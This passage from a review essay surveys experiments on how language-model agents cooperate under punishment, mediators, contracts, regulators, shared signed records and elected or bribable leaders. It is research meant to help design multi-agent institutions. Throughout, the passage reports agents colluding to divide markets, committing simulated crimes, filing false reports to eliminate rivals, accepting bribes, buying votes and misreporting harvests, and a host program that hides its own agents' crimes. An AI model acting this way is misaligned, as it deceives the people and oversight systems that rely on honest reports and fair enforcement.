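A model may also recognise a well-known experiment from its training data and reproduce the published result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues named the public goods game in their prompt. When they described it as a community project instead, Llama behaved almost the same, but o1-mini free-rode in 46% of its decisions, down from 69%.

A model could still recognise a game's rules under another name, so Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of several games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so people who reject low offers give up points to punish the proposer. In the changed version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models did this consistently, and it was the only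 one trained to reason. Another rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, much like people, who tend to reject offers below about a third.

Recognition cannot easily explain why punishment lowered contributions, however. A model that repeated the famous results would have contributed more when punishment was possible.

Details unrelated to the incentives can also change the results. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had models play in English and Vietnamese and found that the wording sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

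All four main experiments, by Guzman Piedrahita, Teo, Vallinder and Horiguchi and their respective colleagues, used groups of copies of one model. Copies tend to behave alike, which can leave nobody to punish. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' main runs, Llama and GPT-4o always contributed more than 5 tokens, so their preference for rewards may mean only that they met no free-riders. People in the original experiment also ended with almost no free-riders, but they punished some along the way. Outside the laboratory, agents will often deal with agents built on other models, which may behave less predictably than copies.

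### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that giving language-model agents the option to punish does not by itself make them cooperate. Teo and Bin Tareaf both found this, using different prompts and several families of models, and it contradicts the textbook result, which a model might have memorised. But the largest models they tested had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Teo's largest model also chose whom to punish more sensibly than the smaller ones did, so more capable models might use punishment better.

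Horiguchi and colleagues found that agents can turn against those who enforce a rule, even when nobody has instructed them to protect cheats. The evidence comes from two runs with one model, in which all the agents had instructions to be bold and vengeful, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

The comparisons between particular models are the most outdated findings, because developers have since replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the o1 models. The claim that reasoning makes models free-ride comes from three OpenAI models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested in early 2025, and the results differed widely among those three. o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode in 69% and 51% of their decisions, but the newer o3-mini did so in 7%, 0% and 30% at its low, medium and high settings.

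## Is it better to punish violations or to make them impossible?

Language-model agents use punishment poorly, and an agent loses some of its own payoff when it punishes another. A designer can avoid that loss, and perhaps the poor use of punishment, by having software enforce the rules. The software can either fine an agent after a violation or block the violation.

### What deterrence requires

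*Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), by the economist Gary Becker, bases a theory of crime on the condition that the chance of punishment times its size, *p* × *s*, must exceed the gain from breaking the rule, *g*. The theory favours heavy fines and few inspections because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is nearly free. A fine of 10 for half of all violations and a fine of 100 for one in twenty both cost a violator 5 per violation on average. This saving is limited among artificial agents because an agent cannot pay more than it owns and learning agents learn slowly from rare fines. Research cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues also suggests that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to harsher penalties.

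Prevention removes the gain from breaking a rule, so it doesn't depend on how likely or severe the punishment is. But the software has to recognise a violation before it happens, whereas a regulator can examine the results afterwards.

### Mediators and contracts

Some arrangements let agents choose whether to restrict themselves. One example is a mediator, a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan published in advance. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) illustrates how a mediator can solve a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. Suppose a mediator joins the earlier game and plans to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but to defect on an agent's behalf if only that agent delegates.

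| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating directly. If B does anything else, A gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. A therefore never does worse by delegating, and delegation by both is a Nash equilibrium. Defection by both is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner defects gets 1 whether it defects or delegates.

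The plan works because the mediator defects for an agent that delegates alone. If it cooperated for that agent, A could get 3 by defecting whenever B delegated. Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators by reinforcement learning alongside the agents and met a similar problem. When they trained the mediator only to maximise total reward, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator's plan didn't suit them or because they could exploit the agents that had delegated. It helped to add constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent.

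A mediator of this kind is prevention by consent. No agent has to delegate, but one that does can no longer defect.

A contract changes the payoffs by making agents pay each other depending on what each does. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2, and a program collects the money. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1, while cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is better in both cases, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. The contract is a sanction that the agents accept in advance, under which every violation is detected and the victim receives the payment.

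### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators and contracts with repetition and reputation in CoopEval, a set of tests they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They used six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma, and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether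 to share the returns or keep them.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation in these games. With a mediator or a contract, any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game can occur in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with sufficiently detailed records, if the continuation probability is high enough. The proof for mediation resembles grim trigger. Every player proposes, votes for and delegates to only the mediator that produces the desired outcome, and if another mediator wins the vote, they all play the original equilibrium. The theorem does not rule out bad outcomes, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

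In the experiments with mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. In the experiments with repetition and reputation, the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and the agents could see the last three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues tested each possible match-up of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

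| | All models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with records of earlier partners too** | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, with the partner's own record** | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation of users who keep switching to whichever models earn more. All six models start with equal shares. Over 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than the others against the current population and shrinks if it earns less. Without a mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often, and leaves the rest earning less. With a mediator, models that fail to delegate lose share. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation in the mixed population. It sometimes worked out that delegating was its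 best choice but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". As such models disappear, the rest meet more partners that delegate, and their scores rise.

The simulation could only change the shares of six existing models. It could not produce a new model better at exploiting a mediator or a contract, so a score of 1.00 does not show that these mechanisms would withstand agents trained to beat them.

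GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains most of contracts' advantage over mediation in the mixed population. After selection, contracts and mediation did equally well. But a contract can move a lot of points from one player to another. Claude averaged only 0.56 under contracts, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to the occasional defectors.

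Reputation did worst. Records of a partner's earlier partners should help an agent tell whether the partner was cheating or punishing a cheat, but the models cooperated slightly less when they had this information. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history.

### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen's simulated market was much more complicated than these games. It had three goods, and each of the 18 agents could produce only one of them, at a cost of 1 per unit. An agent gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to trade. It dealt only with seven to nine neighbours, and a fifth of its stock spoiled each round. An agent could accept an offer and deliver, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

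Ng and Shen added the first cheating programs after round 50, and in the last 50 rounds cheating programs made up 16 of the 34 participants. They ran the market once with talk alone and once with each of seven additions. The totals below are the original agents' average earnings over 200 rounds.

| Added to talk | How it worked | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | A program carried out the trade if both sides delegated it | 1,556 |
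| **Choice of neighbours** | Agents could cut links and request new ones | 1,352 |
| **Regulator** | A program warned, fined and suspended frequent cheats | 1,288 |
| **Nothing** | – | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | An agent that broke a signed contract paid its victim 6 | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation** | Everybody saw a score for each agent | 1,105 |
| **Court** | A victim paid 1 to complain, and a guilty agent paid 5, of which the victim got 3 | 852 |
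| **Peer sanctions** | An agent could pay 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

The agents delegated about 58% of their trades to the mediator. With mediation, average earnings grew from 359 in the first 50 rounds to 407 in the last 50, even though cheats made up almost half the market by then. With talk alone, average earnings fell from 318 to 283.

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. The highest- and lowest-ranked mechanisms fit that conclusion, but the regulator also punished agents and did slightly better than talk alone. Agents had to pay to use the two worst mechanisms, the court and peer sanctions, while the regulator imposed fines at no cost to the other agents. The poor results for the court and peer sanctions may therefore be due more to who pays for enforcement than to punishment itself.

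Each setup was run only once, so small differences mean little. In a later test of mediation, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents instructed to sabotage the market. The first version of these agents raised the other agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs gave the others more opportunities to trade, but chance could have produced a difference of this size. Mediation's 29% lead over talk alone is about twice as large. The 7% gap between contracts and talk alone is only half as large, so contracts may have done no real harm.

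Even so, contracts were the best mechanism in CoopEval but a mediocre one in the market. Without a contract, the players in CoopEval's one-shot games defected almost every time, so they had a lot to gain by signing. In the market, neighbours traded repeatedly and remembered who had cheated them, and they already did fairly well by talking. Agents that intended to deliver anyway got little from a contract except the risk of a penalty.

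Contracts also took more work in the market than in CoopEval, where the agents voted once and the winning contract covered every possible action in a small game. In the market, agents had to propose, review, sign and fulfil a separate contract for each deal, while delegating a trade to the mediator took one action and no fee. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They made 2,717 trades over the whole run, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

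Ng and Shen's penalty was also weaker. CoopEval's agents set the payments in their own contracts, and the theorem assumes payments larger than anything a player could gain by defecting. Ng and Shen fixed the penalty at 6, twice the value of one unit. An agent that held back four units could exchange them elsewhere for goods worth 12 to it, pay the 6 and still come out ahead. Agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due, and Ng and Shen think these breaches made others less willing to sign.

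### Fines against collusion

Software cannot block a violation that consists of a pattern of individually harmless acts. Suppose two firms can each make the same two products. They can raise prices by dividing the market, so that each leaves one product to the other. No single production decision breaks a rule, and a firm may also specialise because it can make one product more cheaply.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fines could stop language-model agents from colluding in this way. In each round, two agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs using the same model and three mixed pairs. In one condition there were no rules against collusion, in another the agents' instructions banned it, and in the third a regulator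 enforced the rule.

The regulator was an ordinary program that looked for signs of collusion in quantities and market shares. When it found them, it first warned a firm, then fined it and, in the worst cases, temporarily suspended it. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm could earn credits towards a lower fine once the market became more competitive, and it received a notice of its status each round.

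Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues start from Becker's condition, with the extra profit from collusion as the gain. Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit from $800 to $1,000 a round. A fine of 35% of that profit costs the firm $350, so on average it cancels the $200 gain only if the regulator catches at least 57% of violations. With a 75% fine the regulator needs to catch 27%, and with a 100% fine, 20%. Raising the fine for repeat offenders makes up for imperfect detection.

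| | No rules | Written ban | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average level of collusion (0 to 4)** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Combined profit of the two firms** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Each column covers 90 runs. The regulator reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the written ban made no reliable difference. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

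The threat of fines alone did not stop firms from breaking the rule. The regulator took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Many firms evidently changed their behaviour only after breaking the rule, or not at all.

This is good evidence that language-model agents can respond to sanctions when a program imposes them automatically and often. But the regulator and the researchers both measured collusion by market shares and specialisation, so a firm that learned to stay below the regulator's thresholds would have looked less collusive even if it still colluded. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. The lower profits suggest a real change, though the fines account for part of the drop. The regulated firms also got feedback every round, while the firms with the written ban did not. A test in which the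 regulator sent the same notices but collected no fines would show how much the money mattered.

### A town where software refuses crimes

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention with sanctions in CoordX World, a simulated town with ten agents. They modelled it on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a town of ten agents using xAI's Grok model turned violent and all of them died within four days. The agents in CoordX World also used a version of Grok, and each had its own character. They had 39 tools for actions such as working, talking and voting. Four of the tools were for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

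In the first study, no crimes were completed in three runs where software blocked all four types of crime. The software blocked 87 attempts, 73 of them by an agent named Anchor. Blocking crimes did not solve the town's other problems, and in one run seven of the ten agents died because they ran out of energy. Keeping a signed record of every action, without blocking or punishing any, did not make the town stable.

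Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried a quota for each type of crime. In one run, agents used up their intimidation quota and switched to punching. A designer who blocks only the most common violation may therefore see more of the others.

The second study added sanctions. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the software penalised the offender at once. In one condition, reports relied on witnesses, and the chance of proof matched the rate at which police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action over similar crimes. In the other, the software checked each report against the signed record, so every report of a real crime led to a sanction. The table shows totals from five runs in each condition.

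| | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| **No enforcement** | 152 | 39 |
| **Sanctions, proof by witnesses** | 249 | 18 |
| **Sanctions, proof by signed record** | 251 | 9 |
| **Refusal** | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions than without enforcement, but only because of one agent, Anchor. The other nine agents committed fewer than half as many crimes when sanctions were possible. The number of crimes varied widely between runs with the same rules, from 2 to 123 in one condition, so neither difference is certain. Agents had to walk to the police station to file a report, and few did.

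In the third study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. The software confirmed 92% of reports with the signed record and 42% with witnesses. The other 8% of reports with the record did not match any crime. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses, and the record had fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs. But the instructions in the record condition also told agents that a reported crime was always proven, so the difference may have come from this statement rather than the proof itself.

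Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. After a sanction, the same agent typically committed its next crime one simulated hour later. Anchor committed fewer crimes with the signed record than with witnesses, 107 instead of 126, but nothing suggests that any particular sanction made it stop.

Becker's condition helps explain why. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report was proven. Agents reported about 33% of crimes, so the expected loss with the signed record was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points. Witnesses could prove 48.6% of intimidation reports, which lowered the expected loss to about 34 points. In both cases, the expected loss was smaller than the 80-point gain.

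The sanctions were too weak to deter even an agent that calculated perfectly. With the signed record, the sanctions would have outweighed the gain from crime if agents had reported 38% of crimes instead of 33%, or if the penalty had been about 245 instead of 210. With witnesses, agents would have had to report 78% of crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that deterrence could not replace prevention in this town, but they did not test a penalty large enough to make crime unprofitable.

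A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor either. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, not as a loss. An agent instructed to pursue something other than what a sanction takes away has little reason to respond to it. The firms in the collusion experiment, by contrast, had instructions to pursue profit, which their fines reduced.

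Reporting also put agents at risk. In the second study, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, and in the third they committed 32. Victims who expect this have a reason not to report crimes, which makes punishment even less likely. A system that blocks crimes avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reports.

These results come from one model and mostly from one badly behaved character, with three to five runs of each condition. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed the rules for refusing actions. They published their hypotheses before the main runs and reported every run, which reduces the risk of selective reporting. But refusal succeeded almost entirely because of the design, since an agent cannot commit a crime if the software ignores the command. The agents also had no way to attack the software,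 and the setup assumed that a single honest program enforced the rules. The researchers dropped that assumption in a fourth study.

### What prevention cannot cover

The software in CoordX World can check which tool an agent uses and how often, but not whether a message is a lie. Agents could still use permitted tools to insult and mislead one another or to conspire against a third agent.

The most effective saboteurs in Ng and Shen's market exploited the same gap by mentioning a real trade, which the recipient could verify, and then claiming that the other party was saving its best offers for someone else, which nobody could check. They also made many tempting offers that they didn't intend to honour. In the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than with the simple cheats. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 13.3% less. Although the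 mediator could guarantee that both sides delivered, it could not make agents trust one another enough to trade.

Prevention can also block useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite tests of CaMeL, a system that limits what an agent can do with untrusted data. Agents completed 77% of a set of tasks with CaMeL and 84% with no defence, and a stricter policy lowered the figure to 67%. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure this effect in their own town, where the four blocked tools had no legitimate use. Making a real payment or deleting a file may be harmful in one situation and necessary in another.

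A sanction allows such exceptions. Suppose a delivery agent can save a shipment worth 500 by blocking a loading bay, which costs the other agents 100. If the software always fines it 100 and passes the money to them, the agent will block the bay and nobody will be worse off. If the software refused the action instead, the net gain of 400 would be lost. But a fine works only if somebody can estimate the harm and the agent can afford to pay for it. No fine could make up for a leaked password or a patient's death, so the software should refuse actions that would cause either, if it can recognise them in time.

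## Who keeps the enforcers honest?

Blocking violations and fining violators both depend on whoever reports violations, judges cases or runs the software. Basu treats officials as players in the same game as everyone else, and artificial enforcers are players too. An agent can file a false report to get rid of a rival, a leader can take a bribe, and a company that hosts the software can exempt its own agents.

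### False reports against rivals

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three environments in which language-model agents compete. In the first, marketing agents write social media posts and 64 simulated users vote on them. In the second, two chatbots answer the same request and simulated users pick the winner of each round. In the third, agents harvest fish from a shared lake, and the stock can collapse if they take too many. Each environment has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent can report another for breaking them. In the simplest mechanism, a single report removes the target, which then earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

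Half the agents in each run were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which related to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They made others by giving them one of three instructions, which ranged from "win at all costs" to an explicit order to use reports as a weapon.

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, although they had been instructed to follow them. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports were false. Nobody had trained or told them to file false reports, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones, so the mechanism was useless. A second model family behaved the same way.

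In the fishery, however, the same fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that overfish. Accurate reporting may also have been easier in the fishery because every agent could see what the others had caught. Agents made bad by instruction reported less accurately. Even those told only to win filed so many false reports that the fishery collapsed within three rounds.

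### Weighing a report by the reporter's record

Ye and Steinhardt then compared the simplest mechanism with four others. In the second, a small language model checks each report and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but a liar goes unpunished and can try again in the next round. The third mechanism also removes the reporter if the model finds no clear violation, which punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

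The last two mechanisms give each agent a reputation as a reporter, based on how many of its reports the checker has upheld (*v*) and rejected (*f*):

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty).

When an agent reports another, the program adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and checks the target only once that score reaches 2/3. Newcomers start with a reputation of 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough to start a check, while one from a known liar is not.

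The outcome depends on how the penalty grows. The table shows three rules applied to an agent with four upheld and four rejected reports. The last column shows how many false reports an agent could include among 300 without ending up below 2/3.

| Rule | Penalty | Reputation after four upheld and four rejected | False reports possible among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | *f* | 6/11, or 0.55 | 100 |
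| **Asymmetric** | 3*f* | 6/19, or 0.32 | 42 |
| **Escalating** | 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*) | 6/37, or 0.16 | 9 |

Under the symmetric rule, an agent can use accurate reports to offset false ones. Multiplying the penalty by 3 makes this harder, but an agent that lies half the time still settles at a reputation of 0.25. Under the escalating rule, each false report carries a larger penalty than the last, so the reputation of such an agent keeps falling towards zero. Starting a single check would take five reports from agents with a reputation of 0.16.

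The escalating rule is also hard on honest agents that make mistakes. If the checker rejects one in twenty of an agent's reports, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.54 after 200, and it eventually approaches zero. The runs lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much.

Ye and Steinhardt tested the symmetric and escalating rules along with the other three mechanisms. They combined three environments with four kinds of bad agent to make 12 settings, with eight runs per setting. The score compares how readily a mechanism removes violators with how readily it removes agents that broke no norm. Higher is better, and removing agents at random would score 1.

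| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove anyone reported** | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| **Check each report** | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| **Check, and remove false reporters** | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| **Reputation, symmetric** | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| **Reputation, escalating** | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

No mechanism was best in every setting. Removing false reporters came first most often, in five settings, but in all five the bad agents' instructions hinted at or demanded abuse of reports. Against fine-tuned chatbots, removing false reporters did worse than random removal. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight it also needed less checking than the mechanism that checks every report. It is the safest choice for a designer who does not know what kind of cheat to expect.

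Small differences between the scores mean little. In a separate test with four runs per setting, Ye and Steinhardt raised the escalating rule's multiplier from 3 to 5 to 7. In one chatbot setting, the score rose from 3.13 to 6.61, then fell to 3.64. They attribute such jumps to chance.

The paper also acknowledges that a clever agent could try to deceive the checker, which the bad agents it tested did not attempt. All five mechanisms assume that the platform applying them is honest.

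### A host that cheats

In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues dropped this last assumption. They divided the ten agents of CoordX World among three organisations, A, B and C. Organisation C had four agents, including Anchor, which was responsible for most of the crime in the earlier studies. In two conditions, C hosted the platform, so it ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. C was honest in one of these conditions and cheated in the other.

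C cheated according to a script. It let its own agents' crimes through and deleted them from the log. Every four simulated hours, it had one of its agents falsely accuse one of A's or B's agents of intimidation.

The other two conditions had no host. Each organisation kept its own copy of a signed record and checked every action itself. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the actor's accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation other than the accused's found a signed entry for the crime. C was again honest in one condition and tried the same cheats in the other. Each condition had five runs of two simulated days.

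When C was honest, neither system had any crimes, so a central host worked as well as the shared record. When C cheated as host, its agent Anchor committed all 71 crimes. C upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports, punishing an innocent agent each time. With the shared record, A and B refused all 79 crimes that C tried to let through, and none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

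These results followed from the design, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues treat them as checks that the experiment worked. A host that controls the log and the verdicts can cheat, and the rules of the shared record never relied on C's word about its own agents or its own accusations. The study shows what such a record can do if it works as intended. It did not measure how often real hosts cheat or test whether a determined attacker could break the record.

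The victims, the agents of A and B, kept filing useless complaints and did not strike back. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop complaining or to retaliate. On the first day they suffered 11 crimes and filed 3 complaints, and on the second they suffered 21 and filed 24. They attempted 5 crimes against C's agents, compared with 6 when the host was honest. No agent proposed removing any of C's agents, although the rules allowed it.

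Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that we cannot currently rely on agents to notice or correct a dishonest host. But the instructions in all four conditions told agents that the software refused crimes and that the record would prove any crime they reported. This was false under the cheating host. The victims may have kept complaining because they believed their instructions, and they had only two days to learn otherwise.

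The shared record has a weakness that the study did not test. Every other organisation must accept an action, so each of them can veto it. C enforced the rules honestly on A and B, but a more ambitious cheat could have vetoed its rivals' legitimate actions or refused to confirm an ally's crime.

### Leaders who take bribes

A leader with the power to punish removes the second-order free-rider problem, because nobody else has to punish free riders. But the leader can then sell leniency. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment in Canada in which people played a public goods game whose leader changed every round. In one version, players could also offer the leader money, and the leader could respond to each player by taking the money, punishing the player or doing nothing. Contributions were 25% lower in this version.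 Leaders with more power to punish were about twice as likely to accept bribes.

Muthukrishna and three colleagues also tried making the leader's behaviour public. This raised contributions when leaders were strong or contributing paid well, but not to the level reached without bribery. When leaders were weak and contributing paid badly, showing everybody only the leader's own contribution lowered contributions further, and showing every decision had no effect. Muthukrishna's explanation is that people learn from publicity what others do, so if they have no norm against bribery, they learn only how much to pay.

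Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, adapted this game for language-model agents and ran it 4,320 times. In each game, five copies of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 played 15 rounds with the same leader. Each player received 10 points a round, and each point contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the game. The leader could fine the others up to a limit. In some games, players could also send one another points with a private note. The leader could accept points from a player and still fine that player.

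Leaders based on GPT-5.6 Luna fined free-riders less if they offered a payment. When the leader's only instruction was to maximise its own payoff, it fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered nothing and 1.8 if they offered a payment. When it was told to put the group's earnings first, the averages were 2.3 and 0.7.

This is enough to undo the enforcement. Suppose each point contributed returns 0.5 to the contributor, so a player who contributes all 10 points ends up 5 points worse off than if they had kept them. A free-rider who pays the leader nothing is fined 7.7 points and would do better to contribute, provided the leader does not fine contributors. A free-rider who pays the leader 1 point loses 2.8 points, including that payment, and does better than by contributing.

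The leader does badly from this exchange too, getting 1 point from the payment when that player's full contribution would bring 5. A self-interested leader could also have accepted the point and imposed the fine anyway. These leaders therefore seem to have been returning a favour more than seeking a profit, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

Allowing payments lowered the earnings of all the GPT groups, by between 5.5% and 8.4% when dealings with the leader were private. Players based on Claude Haiku 5.5 hardly ever offered the leader anything, and leaders told to value the group's earnings tended to punish those that did. But Claude leaders told only to maximise their own payoff fined players more when payments were possible, and their groups earned 11.5% less. Fines in this game destroy points, so even a leader that can't be bribed can harm the group by punishing too much.

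In half the games, all players saw a history of contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's answers and fines. Baltaji and Varshney also ran games in which one player followed a script, contributing nothing and offering the leader 1 point every round. The table shows how group earnings changed when the history was public instead of private.

| The leader's instructions | GPT | GPT, with the scripted briber | Claude | Claude, with the scripted briber |
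|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise own payoff** | −7.3% | −15.2% | +3.7% | −4.5% |
| **Also maximise the group's earnings** | −1.5% | −12.4% | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| **Put the group's earnings first** | −2.0% | −3.5% | +9.1% | −8.6% |

With the briber present, publicity lowered average earnings in all six rows, and four of the drops are too large to plausibly be due to chance, even allowing for twelve comparisons. Without the briber, the effects are mixed and much less certain.

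The two models seem to have reacted to different parts of the history. GPT players offered their leaders 9 to 16 times as much when they could see the briber's behaviour as when it was private, which fits Muthukrishna's explanation. Claude players did not copy the bribes, but they contributed less under two of the three kinds of leader. The history revealed everything at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a free-rider from that of seeing a lenient leader. Publicity might also work better where players can replace the leader, which nobody could do here.

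### Managers who face elections

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave agents that power. Five agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game, with one of them as manager. Only the manager sees what each agent contributed, and it can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from an agent, and each token spent on rewards gives an agent 3. In most versions, the agents vote for a manager every five rounds, after speeches and private messages. The study used six models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

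Agents contributed more often in groups with managers, but most of the improvement may have come from communication. Grok contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager or the ability to talk, and in 100% with both. Qwen went from 0% to between 56% and 76%. When Seyedin and colleagues allowed talk without a manager, Grok reached 95% and Qwen 62%.

Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round encouraged vote-buying. Only Claude and Qwen sent private offers to trade favours for votes when the manager was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did so when there was a salary. Qwen made 26 such offers per 100 turns, Claude nearly 24, and Grok only 1.4. The parties kept 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace. The harm from these deals is hard to judge, because Claude made many of them and its groups were among the highest earners.

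Some agents broke more of their promises to contribute when the manager punished anonymously, without a public explanation. Claude broke 2.0%, GPT-4o 2.4% and Grok 4.3%, while all three kept every promise when punishment was public. Qwen broke about 21% either way. The study had only five runs per condition and reports no margins of error, so differences of 2 to 4 percentage points could be chance.

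Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups of identical models kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues found that the opposition split its votes. In a group of five, an incumbent that votes for itself and has one supporter wins with two votes if the other three agents each vote for themselves. A run-off between the top two candidates might help. But in the groups that combined five of the six models, agents contributed something at least 99% of the time under an elected manager, so those voters may have had little reason to want a new one.

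Elections worked better in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), where agents share a resource that regrows after each harvest. Before every harvest, candidates propose policies and the other agents vote. Elected leaders raised the group's welfare score by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. Only the winner sees how much each agent really harvested, and it can misreport the figures to hide its own overharvesting. But rival candidates can challenge the report, and the real figures come out in later rounds.

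These leaders could propose a policy but could not fine anyone or seize the harvest, so they had less power to abuse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives leaders much more power. It adapts an experiment in which a human "king" could take everything left in a shared pool, which was enough to destroy the cooperation that groups of equals had sustained. According to Baltaji and Varshney, Borah's language-model leaders also exploited the resource at the group's expense, and fewer groups survived.

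### What the remedies still depend on

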